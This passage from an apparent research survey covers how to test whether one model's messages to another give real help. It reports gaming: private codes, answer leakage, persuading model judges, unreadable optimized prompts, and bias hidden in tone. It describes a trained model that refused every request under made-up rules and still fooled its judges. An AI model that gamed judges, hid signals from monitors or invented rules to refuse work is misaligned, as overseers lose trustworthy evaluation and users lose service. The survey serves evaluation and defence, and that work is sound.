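Some gaming would survive a paraphrase. Most of the errors Mahmoud and colleagues classified concern content, such as giving a related fact instead of the required one, and rewording the answer would not change the fact. The sender can also hide a code in its choice or order of facts, or in numbers if the paraphrase leaves them unchanged. A large performance loss under paraphrase is therefore better evidence of a code than a small loss is of honesty.

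### Explaining the conventions

If a held-out receiver fails to benefit because it doesn't know the training receiver's conventions, a short explanation should help. For instance, an explanation might state that "verify" means running a certain test script, or that the agent should save its results in a particular folder. The explanation can be useful even without a message, so the evaluator has to subtract that effect:

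uplift with explanation = score with explanation and message − score with explanation alone

In the worked example, the trained sender's message gave receiver C an uplift of 21 points. Suppose receiver C scores 47 with the explanation alone and 80 with both the explanation and the message. Its uplift is then 33 points, and its gap to receiver A shrinks from 19 points to 7, so most of the gap was due to conventions.

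But a receiver can also learn a private code from an explanation, as receivers did from the shared dictionary in the covert language experiments, so it matters how much the explanation has to reveal. The evaluator should write it from the documentation of the training receiver's tools and instructions, without using the messages or the answers. If this explanation closes the gap, the messages relied on ordinary conventions. If the gap closes only after someone explains that common words have new meanings, the messages contain a code.

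*SKILLREVISE* attributes Kimi's small gain to conventions but doesn't test that explanation, so its skills would be good candidates for this check. For the spreadsheet skills, the note could tell Gemini that some instructions are workarounds for a weaker model and that it may write complete scripts instead. If Gemini's score then recovered, the harm would have come from following unsuitable advice too faithfully.

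A receiver may also lack the ability to use a message it understands. In a test on long documents, the small Qwen model's own skills lowered its score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised the larger Qwen3.6-27B's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues found that smaller models lost track of the detailed search instructions in such documents. A note about conventions would not solve that problem, so a receiver's failure to recover after getting one doesn't prove gaming.

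Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out unfamiliar instructions by giving the training grader and the panel the same grading prompt and rubric. The panel had all the information the training grader had, though the two may still interpret the prompt differently.

### Reading the messages and the receiver's work

Reading a message can show why it helps, which scores alone can't. To find the most informative messages, an evaluator can adapt Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate to receivers, using several runs for each result. Suppose that between two versions of the sender, receiver A begins to solve 20 tasks that it failed before, and at least one held-out receiver also improves on 12 of them. The evaluator should first read the messages for the other 8 tasks. The rate would be 8 out of 20, or 40%, but it would include honest tailoring as well as gaming, so it can't be interpreted as Mahmoud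 and colleagues interpret theirs.

The reader should ask whether the content is true, whether it bears on the task, and why the training receiver would need it more than others. Ideally, the reader sees messages from the trained and untrained senders in random order, without knowing which is which. The evaluator should also look at what the receivers did with the messages. Tang and colleagues found from Gemini's work that it had followed the small model's workarounds and run out of steps, which they could not have learned from the score of 18.1%.

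Asawa and colleagues publish examples of advice from before and after training. In one software task, the untrained advisor wrote a long plan with a guess at the solution. The trained advisor gave a single command to search the code for "statistics", the name of the faulty feature. Any programmer can see why that saves time, and nothing in it is specific to the Gemini model that the advisor trained with. This fits the result that the same advisor also reduced GPT-5's average from 8.1 steps to 7.1.

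A person reading a few messages can miss a code, because a code can consist of ordinary words, as in the color-naming experiments. Finding a clear reason why a message worked is good evidence of honest help, especially if the message still works when paraphrased, and is much stronger evidence than finding nothing suspicious.

One user wants 10-word reviews. The untrained advisor recommended 500 to 600 words, while the trained advisor recommended 8 to 10, which is the information the receiver needed. But the trained advisor also included a finished 11-word sample review, which none of the other checks would reveal. Any receiver could copy the sample and earn a reward of 0.91.

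## Catching messages that give the answer away

Answer leakage produces no transfer gap, because every receiver can copy a stated answer. In a transfer test, leakage can even look better than a good explanation, which often suits some receivers better than others.

### When a stated answer is a fault

Stating the answer is fine if the user only wants the answer. A tax advisor that writes down the correct refund has done its job. Its uplift reflects how often it is right, so the developers might not need the receiver.

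Leaking the answer is a fault when the message was meant to do something other than deliver it. A student who copies an answer still can't solve the next problem alone. An explanation should show why the answer is right, and someone checking a reasoning trace needs steps that lead to the conclusion. Leakage also misleads developers if the sender sees the correct answers during training but won't have them once deployed, because the high score then comes from those answers.

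### Copying an answer or continuing the reasoning

*Reasoning that Travels* shows how to find out which of these a receiver is doing. The study used three senders (two versions of Qwen3-4B, and gpt-oss-20b) and four weaker receivers (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B), which makes 12 pairs. It covered three benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In ZebraLogic, the solver uses clues to fill in a grid of houses and their attributes. The procedure has four steps:

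1. The sender writes a full reasoning trace for each problem.
2. The researchers cut the trace into ten portions of similar length. They show the receiver the first portion, then the first two, and so on.
3. At each point, the receiver makes five attempts in which it must answer at once and five in which it may reason further. Its most common answer counts.
4. The researchers note when the receiver is first correct and when the trace first states the correct answer.

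Full traces brought the receivers very close to the senders' own accuracy. The average difference was 0.2 points on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic. On their own, the receivers had solved only 16% to 46% of the AIME problems. These scores don't show whether the traces had explained anything, but the timing of the first successes does:

| Benchmark | First successes before the trace stated the full answer, answering at once | The same, free to reason |
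|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | – |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

When the receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, so they were mostly copying it. With Qwen3-4B as the sender, the accuracy of all four receivers rose almost together as the trace grew, although only two of them were Qwen models, so a transfer test would have found no gap between same-family and different-family receivers.

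Agreement between receivers was also mostly a sign of copying. *Reasoning that Travels* looked for points where all four receivers gave the same answer to an AIME problem without reasoning further. In 91.7% of cases where they agreed for two portions of the trace in a row, the trace had already stated the correct answer.

When the receivers were free to reason, 88.1% of first successes on AIME came before the trace stated the answer. This figure overstates how much the traces helped, because it apparently includes problems that the receivers could have solved without one. The researchers also examined 494 partial traces that did not yet contain the correct answer but enabled a receiver to solve a problem it had failed without a trace. A model classified 235 of these traces as setting up an approach and 234 as making concrete progress, such as deriving an equation. The other 25 were mixed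 or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is only approximate.

The AIME figures also depend on how the researchers detected leakage. They searched the trace for the correct answer as a standalone number. A small number can appear in a calculation by coincidence, and the search would then place the leak too early. This would make the 94.5% too high and the 88.1% too low.

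On MMLU-Pro, the receivers differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same until near its end. Many of their early correct answers therefore came from their own knowledge, and the researchers don't credit them to the trace. On both MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, the researchers used a language model to find stated answers, and its labels matched theirs in all 100 cases they checked.

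On ZebraLogic, when receivers answered without further reasoning, the trace contained 82.8% of the grid's cells on average by the first success, so the receiver had little left to fill in. The fact that 40.1% of these first successes came before the trace contained the complete grid is therefore only weak evidence against copying. With further reasoning, the receivers needed only 37.7% of the cells. A detector that looks only for complete answers would have missed most of what these traces revealed.

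Evaluators can use the same two conditions on any set of messages. If messages help only when they contain the answer, the receiver is copying it. If a partial message helps a receiver that is allowed to reason further, the message contains something the receiver can use in its reasoning.

### Cutting the message before the answer

The simplest remedy is to cut each message just before it states the answer and measure the uplift from the part that remains. When Roytburg and colleagues left out partial traces that contained the answer, the new ranking of writers still correlated with the original at 0.84 on average.

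Finding the right place to cut a message is hard. A search for "24" misses "two dozen" and "20 + 4". Even a cut right before the answer can leave "12 × 17 =" at the end of the message, which any receiver can complete. In a task like ZebraLogic, the message gives the answer away bit by bit, so there is no single place to cut.

Some messages state the answer so early that cutting them off before the answer leaves almost nothing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed a model the correct answers to mathematics problems and asked it for reasoning that reached them (*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*). The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of these traces, compared with 26.6% when the model had not seen the answer.

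Cutting a message off at the answer also removes whatever follows, such as a check of the result or a remark on when the method applies. The uplift from the shortened message can therefore understate how much honest help the full message contained. If the answer appears only once, replacing it with a blank removes less of that help.

### Blocking messages that reveal the answer

Developers can also block leaking messages before the receiver sees them, or penalize the sender for writing them. Either way, they must decide what counts as a leak. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, uses a broad definition that includes parts of the answer, equivalent forms and key intermediate results that the student should have found. If the question is 2 × 12, a tutor that writes "20 + 4" has leaked the answer. The gate that Xu and colleagues used for their teacher blocks only the final answer, because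 they wanted to allow worked steps and partial solutions.

A narrow definition of leakage would let a sender give away most of a ZebraLogic grid, while a broad one can block ordinary teaching. Leakage rates are hard to compare across studies that use different definitions. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge model found leaks in no more than 5% of teachers' messages, but it counted only information that "trivially helped" the student. The rate was lowest for teachers without access to the answer, so withholding the answer from the sender is a sensible precaution when the sender can do without it.

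Penalizing a model for giving the answer away reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. One version lost its reward whenever a judge model found that it had made a false statement or handed over the solution. Another version had no such penalties. A different judge later found that the penalized version handed over the solution in 31% of dialogs and the unpenalized version in 61%. Each version was trained only once.

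The remaining 31% may be leaks that the training judge missed, since training rewards a sender for leaks that its judge doesn't recognize. Evaluators should therefore use a different judge for the final test and read enough of the messages themselves to support their claim. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers read 100 hints and found none that revealed the answer. If 3% of all hints had revealed it, a sample of 100 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

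### Scoring leaking and non-leaking messages separately

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the leaking messages and scored them as a separate group. They wanted to know whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will answer. With the correct answer in place of the model's, the same method works for uplift:

1. Give the receiver each message without the task. If it still gets the answer, count the message as leaking.
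2. Calculate the uplift separately for leaking and non-leaking messages.
3. Average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

leakage-adjusted score = (uplift with leaking messages + uplift with non-leaking messages) / 2

Suppose 160 of 200 messages leak the answer and produce an uplift of 35 points, while the other 40 produce an uplift of 5. The ordinary uplift is 29 points and the adjusted score is 20. The adjustment keeps the many leaking messages from hiding how little the others help. For a transfer test, reporting both groups is better than reporting only the average, because the 5-point uplift from the messages that don't leak is the most informative result.

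The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On a set of commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the reader predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human explanations scored 14.7.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as bad in itself, because a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. By their measure, about 85% of human explanations leaked on the commonsense questions and about 97% on a task of judging how two sentences relate. Such high rates leave few messages in the non-leaking group, so the estimate of its uplift is uncertain. If 200 tasks give a standard error of 3 points, 40 similar tasks give one of about 6.7.

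The leakage test also makes mistakes. The researchers judged 600 explanations and found that 428 leaked, but the model acting as reader had missed 87 of these. By the researchers' judgment, 41% of the explanations the model classed as non-leaking did leak. The test can also flag a message that doesn't leak, because the receiver guessed correctly. With four options, a receiver will guess correctly a quarter of the time even if the message is useless. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* handles this by giving a model the answer options without the question, both with and without the hint, and counting only an increase in accuracy as leakage.

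Another problem is that the two groups contain different tasks. If a sender tends to state the answer when a problem is easy, the non-leaking group will consist mostly of hard problems, and its lower uplift may be due to their difficulty rather than the lack of leakage.

Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help only in combination with the task. Their objective was

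α log P(answer | task, explanation) − (1 − α) log P(answer | explanation)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part rewards an explanation that helps a reader who has the task, and the second penalizes one that gives the answer to a reader who doesn't. In one case, training reduced leakage from 85.6% to 75.2%. Only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, however, so the training mostly failed to make the explanations more informative.

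### Testing on sibling problems

A sibling problem requires the same method as the original but has a different answer, so a receiver that has only copied the original answer gains nothing on it. Macina and colleagues built 8,671 pairs of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each mathematics problem with new numbers or a new story, then solved its own version in a fresh session. They kept the sibling only if Gemini's two answers to it matched. They also measured how often the student could solve the sibling unaided, and dropped siblings that were too easy, too hard or very different in difficulty from the original.

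After tutoring, the student attempted the sibling 16 times, with its own side of the conversation visible and the tutor's messages hidden. A single written explanation has no student side, so an evaluator would have to either leave the explanation in view or let the receiver take notes before removing it.

Here are the student's gains as a share of headroom:

| Tutor | Dialogs in which it handed over the solution | Gain on the original problem | Gain on the sibling |
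|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on siblings, with penalties | 31% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Trained on siblings, without penalties | 61% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Trained on the original problems, with penalties | 47% | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The gain on sibling problems was much smaller than on the original problems, but it barely depended on how often the tutor gave away the solution. Testing on siblings removed the tutor's benefit from leaking solutions but added no penalty that would make it stop. Sibling uplift therefore measures what the receiver can carry over to a new problem, and the evaluator still has to count leaks separately.

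Part of the gain may not come from the tutor. Macina and colleagues found that even tutors that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of dialogs produced sibling gains of 0.13 to 0.14. They concluded that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts.

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, used a control that can separate the two. A small Qwen model worked on problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers while a stronger model watched and could interrupt once with a message. The student then attempted a new problem that required the same skill, under one of three conditions:

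- with no information about the first problem
- with the first problem, its own unaided attempt and a verdict on that attempt
- with the first problem, the teacher's message, its revised attempt and a verdict

The difference between the last two measures how much the message helps beyond having seen a related problem. On the original problems, the messages corrected 25.5% of answers and spoiled 5.4%, a net gain of 20 points, but they did not reliably improve performance on the new problems. On the brain teasers, the models also tended to give complete solutions where human teachers gave hints.

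If a sibling problem changes only the numbers, a receiver can follow the stated solution line by line without understanding it. If it differs too much from the original, a good explanation of the original may not apply. Some tasks have no useful siblings. Knowing one historical date, for example, doesn't help a receiver find another.

Evaluators should also count how often a receiver answers the sibling problem with the original problem's answer. Such answers are direct evidence of copying, and they can push the sibling uplift below zero.

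### A teacher that sees the solution

In Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, the sender has the full solution and only has to explain it. This makes leakage very easy, so the researchers built a penalty for it into the reward. The teacher is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a second Qwen model of the same size acts as the student. For each explanation,

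reward = understanding − 3 × surprise

*Understanding* is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the words of the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. *Surprise* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the teacher's and the student's predictions differ for each word of the explanation. The teacher has the solution when it predicts, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are the same and grows as the student assigns lower probability to words to which the teacher gives high probability. Both terms give a small extra weight to the worst single word, so that one unexplained step still counts in a long explanation.

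Suppose the teacher is certain that the next word is "204". If that word opens the explanation, the student might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a surprise of −ln 0.001 = 6.9. At the end of a clear derivation, the student might give it a probability of 0.95, for a surprise of 0.05. The teacher can therefore state an answer with little penalty once the explanation has led up to it.

Cetin and colleagues tested the explanations by fine-tuning students on about 17,000 of them, then giving the students new math and science problems without explanations, so copying couldn't help. When the researchers removed the surprise term from the reward, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. Students trained on its output averaged 34.1%, down from 39.2% before training. Students of a teacher trained with the full reward averaged 49.5%.

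The same explanations also helped a student that had played no part in the reward:

| Student | Before training | Trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on the teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The larger student gained 20 points from a much smaller teacher. Its 1.8-point lead over the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces is less certain, since a single AIME problem accounts for 1.1 of those points. The teacher also wrote explanations for a number puzzle it had not trained on, and students that learned from them did better than students trained directly on the puzzle by reinforcement learning. But the teacher and all these students were Qwen models, so the results show transfer only within a family.

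Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the surprise term matters whenever the writer can see the answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on its own reasoning about 935 problems, using only traces that reached the correct answer. Copies trained on reasoning written without the answer in view scored 95.1% on a standard mathematics test, about the same as the original model. Copies trained on reasoning written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the first group scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%.

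Most of the harm came from the instruction to reach the given answer. When the writer could see the answer but was told to derive it first, the score on the standard test recovered to 90.7%. The surprise term should also discourage the writer from stating the answer before deriving it, because a student would not predict the answer at that point.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a trained sender on 200 math problems and a sibling of each, using the training receiver and three receivers from other families. Every receiver has an uplift of 30 points on the original problems and 4 on the siblings, so the transfer gap is zero on both sets.

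The 30-point gain supports the claim that the messages help a wide range of models get these problems right, and it is the number that matters if users only want answers. Together with the zero gap, it is also good evidence against tailoring and private codes, but it doesn't show that the messages explain anything.

The 4 points are the evidence about teaching, and that evidence is weak. With a standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10, so the receivers may have learned nothing they could use elsewhere. Averaging over the four receivers doesn't halve this error, because they all attempted the same problems with the same messages.

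The remaining 26 points aren't necessarily all leakage, since a message can give honest help that applies only to one problem, such as pointing out an overlooked condition. To separate the two, the evaluator removes the answers from the messages and repeats the test. The untrained sender's messages go through the same tests:

| Test | Uplift, untrained sender | Uplift, trained sender | Training gain |
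|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Original problems, answers removed | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Siblings | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In this case, 19 of the trained sender's 30 points depended on the stated answers, compared with 2 of the untrained sender's 12. Training made the sender give the answer more often but did not improve its explanations.

Before concluding that the messages teach little, the evaluator should give the receivers a good worked solution to each original problem, written by a person, and test them on the siblings again. If their uplift is 15 points, the receivers could have learned something that the sender's messages didn't convey. If it is also about 4 points, the evaluator can't use these siblings to tell a good explanation from a poor one and needs a better set.

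## Looking for content that works on every current model

Like answer leakage, content that exploits a weakness common to all current models leaves no transfer gap. It can persuade model judges, help receivers through text that people can't read, or pass on improper information through something as visible as tone. To find it, evaluators need other checks besides testing on more models.

### Persuasion that works across families

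The clearest example is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which examined whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to game. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9 and trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They then used the Qwen3 models as judges to train other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on open-ended requests. During training, gpt-oss-120b also scored answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

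When the training judge was a Qwen3 model that didn't reason, the score it gave rose while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Scoring with a held-out judge would reveal this. With Qwen3 judges that reasoned at length, both scores rose, though the one from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The researchers read about 100 of the Llama model's answers and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused each request, cited a made-up rule against it and called the refusal correct. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to warn about this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

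They also tested the model on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, got GPT-4.1 to prefer its answers by adding made-up requirements to them.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
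| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The Qwen3 judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, so its approval is weaker evidence than an unrelated judge's would be. When the researchers trained the judges without that reasoning, the models trained with those judges fooled the Qwen3 judges but not gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly, but it has the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. A judge from a third developer would be a stronger test. Models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on the benchmark, so not every training run produces a strategy this effective.

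Tracking held-out scores during training can reveal other kinds of gaming, but it would have missed this one because the held-out scores rose along with the training scores. The sudden acceleration in scores was a clue, but the researchers had to read the answers to learn what it meant.

### A taste that models share

Models can also agree with each other and disagree with people even when nobody has optimized the text to persuade them. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the 21,828 valid choices to test whether models prefer their own writing.

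The models showed no detectable preference for their own text. On average, they chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 points after adjusting for each writer and each judge, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A panel of models from different families would therefore have found almost no gap between the writer's own model and the others, even though the gap between models and people was 41 to 59 points.

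The models in this study are old. A preference that people don't share also isn't necessarily a mistake, since there may be no right answer to which description is better. But if the descriptions are meant for human customers, a high score from all five models would be misleading.

Other studies found similar differences. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality and several other qualities, whichever model wrote it. Its scores differed from those of human judges on all 11 dimensions of creativity. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models scored their own feedback on students' work higher than human experts did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference for model-written text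 when a model judged how relevant documents were to a search. The bias evidently depends on the task, so evaluators should measure it on their own task.

### Text that helps models but means nothing to people

RLPrompt (2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for prompts that raise a model's score. The best prompts were often ungrammatical strings of words, yet they also worked on other models. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that machine-optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns, which are rarer than average in training data. It also cites several earlier findings that such prompts transfer between model families.

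With most of these prompts, nobody knows what the text conveys to the model, if anything. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, studied unreadable text with a known meaning. They produced it in four steps:

1. Shuffle the words of a readable text and insert special characters.
2. Use two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, to propose many versions that each change one token.
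3. Keep the version that the two models are most likely to translate back into the original text.
4. Repeat until the text stops improving or the search reaches its limit.

They then gave the text to these two models and five others, with questions in plain English. One set was about facts concerning things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other had 100 simple math problems.

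| Questions | Models | Original text | Shuffled text | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Math | Two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Math | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

On the math problems, the optimized text beat the shuffled text by 15 points with the two models used in the search and by 27 with the other five. A transfer test with shuffled text as the baseline would have shown a negative gap.

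The two Llama and two GPT models in the test are all related to Vicuna, which is a version of Llama trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so the five models are less independent than they look. The fifth, Gemma-2-9B, still gained 30 points on the invented facts and 20 on the math problems, so the text also works on a model family not used in the search.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the message is for. Duan and colleagues argue that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. The facts are true and the receiver needs them, so the message does help by the definition of uplift. But the same text is useless as an explanation for a person. If nobody has recovered the meaning of an optimized prompt, an evaluator can't tell whether it conveys something true or triggers a quirk that all the models share.

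A prompt optimized for one model doesn't always improve others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimized prompts on chess puzzles and tested them on other models with the same puzzles. Only the prompt optimized for the model Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points.

### Open signals that any model can read

A message can also pass on information it shouldn't contain, in a form that any reader can use. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize loan applications and then predict the decision from the summary alone. In the data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The legitimate rule, whether income exceeds expenses, matched only 70% of the decisions. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and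 penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to predict about 90% of the decisions correctly.

Anwar and colleagues then compared how much the summaries helped the trained model with how much they helped its untrained version. Both models also saw the application with the nationality removed.

| Question | Trained model, accuracy with summary | Untrained model, accuracy with summary | Normalized gap |
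|---|---|---|---|
| What is the applicant's nationality? | 44% | 46% | 0.00 |
| What was the decision? | 88% | 88% | −1.00 |

The gap of −1.00 means the untrained model gained twice as much from the summary as the trained one, about 22 points compared with 11. Both could infer the decision from the summary's tone. Anwar and colleagues expect any capable model to do the same, which is plausible, but both models here came from the same Qwen model.

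Neither reader could tell the applicant's nationality, even though nationality had determined the tone. To infer it, a reader would have to know which tone went with which nationality. So an evaluator who looked for improper information by asking models to recover the nationality would have found nothing.

A more direct test is to change only the nationality in each application and have the sender write a new summary. If the tone changes consistently, nationality is influencing the message. The same test works for any fact that a message should ignore.

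An open signal can also turn into a private code. Anwar and colleagues based their experiment on one by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the model first used tone and then, after much longer training, developed a code that the untrained model couldn't read. So a zero gap midway through training is weak evidence about the final version.

### Checks that use something other than models

No single check finds all of this content:

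| Check | Persuasion of judges | Unreadable text that helps | Improper signal in the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | Often notice it | Get no help from it | May respond to it as models do |
| Outcomes that don't depend on opinion | Give it no credit | Count it as real help | Give it less credit if the recorded outcomes are fair |
| Paraphrase | Removes the style but may keep invented claims | Can show whether it has a readable meaning | Removes the signal only if the new tone is neutral |
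| Reading a sample | Usually reveals it | Reveals it, but not why it works | Reveals it only if the reader compares groups |

#### Human readers

A person can serve as a held-out receiver, or can judge whether a message is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the second method. A large model, the prover, solved school math problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether the solutions were correct. The prover was rewarded in one role for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in another for convincing it with incorrect ones. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest ones. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct.

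When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. Solutions from the prover–verifier game were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on those from the game.

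Training worked when the verifier had been pretrained with about 60 to 1,000 times less computing power than the prover. When the verifier was as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to follow. A weaker receiver may therefore be a better stand-in for people than a strong one, although Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings could also explain the difference.

People can have the same weaknesses as models. As training continued, the deliberately incorrect solutions became harder for both the contractors and the verifier to detect. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is a reason not to treat human approval as proof.

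The prover trained for legibility also reached only 60% accuracy, compared with 80% when trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this drop by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version of the older method. But they didn't test the solutions on people, so they can't show that people find them easier to check.

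Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested people as receivers in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. Their sender describes one of four images, and a listener has to pick it out. They trained the sender only with model listeners, favoring short descriptions that led to the right choice, and then had it play 20-turn games with people. For photographs, its descriptions became 41% shorter during the game and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. For abstract shapes, the figures were 29% and 27%. Training on models can therefore produce messages that help people, at least when the sender starts from human language. The reward also mattered, since descriptions from a sender trained only for success became 7% longer.

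Without human language as a starting point, models and people develop somewhat different codes. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B models and 15 mixed pairs. Each pair was given random made-up words for colored shapes and used them to identify shapes to each other. After the game, 84% of the labels from human pairs were unique, compared with 62% from model pairs. The models' labels were also longer and more ambiguous, so the listener had to rely more on the available choices to work out which shape was meant.

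The mixed pairs developed languages more like those of people than those of models. They communicated successfully about 66% of the time, compared with 80% for the human pairs in their last round and 25% for guessing. A developer who wants messages that people can use might therefore include some people among the training receivers and keep others for the final test.

Human tests need many participants. Someone who has read a message can't then attempt the same task without it, so the evaluator has to compare different people on each task. Suppose 50% of people succeed without the message and 70% succeed with it. If each person attempts one task, the evaluator needs about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the message raises success only to 60%, each group needs almost 390. Having each person attempt several tasks, some with a message and some without, reduces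 the number of people needed. Even so, human tests are best suited to finding large differences, such as the gap of 41 to 59 points in Żatuchin's analysis.

Participants also need enough background knowledge and time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may make mistakes even when following a prescribed check. The evaluator should therefore include some messages known to be good and some known to be bad, and measure how often people tell them apart.

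#### Outcomes that don't depend on opinion

Tasks with checkable results, such as chess puzzles, are the simplest protection against persuasion, but they don't expose the other two kinds of content. Duan and colleagues' unreadable text raised accuracy on problems with definite answers, so an automatic grader would give it full credit. In the loan experiment, the recorded decisions were biased, so using them as the correct answers rewarded the bias. If the evaluator used the legitimate rule instead, a reader relying on tone alone would match it only about 70% of the time, while a reader whose summary stated the applicant's income and expenses could match it every time.

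#### Paraphrase

Paraphrasing can show how much of a message's effect comes from its style. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting two competing answers in the same style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. But a faithful paraphrase would keep an invented rule, so it wouldn't remove that rule's effect.

For unreadable text, the evaluator can have an unrelated model translate the message into plain English and give receivers the translation. If most of the uplift remains, the text contained real information. If the uplift disappears, either the text triggered a quirk or the translator missed the meaning. For the loan summaries, the evaluator should ask the model to rewrite them in a neutral tone, because an ordinary paraphrase might preserve the original tone.

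The choice of paraphraser can decide the result. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to rewrite the reasoning traces with four code words so that the gap shrank while the original reader's answers stayed the same. Its rewrites nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden information usable by the comparison reader, whereas rewrites from a paraphraser trained without that goal did not.

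#### Reading a sample

Reading the messages takes little effort, and it exposed the refusals that gpt-oss-120b kept scoring highly. Evaluators should read them before trusting an unusually high score. Reading works best when each message is visibly odd on its own. A single loan summary with a negative tone looks normal, so the reader would have to sort the summaries by nationality and compare the tone of each group.

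If there are too many messages to read, an evaluator could use a classifier to find the ones most worth reading. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* reports that a simple classifier, using a model's internal activations, distinguished optimized prompts from ordinary language with high accuracy. Such a classifier would probably miss persuasive text in fluent English.

### Messages meant only for models

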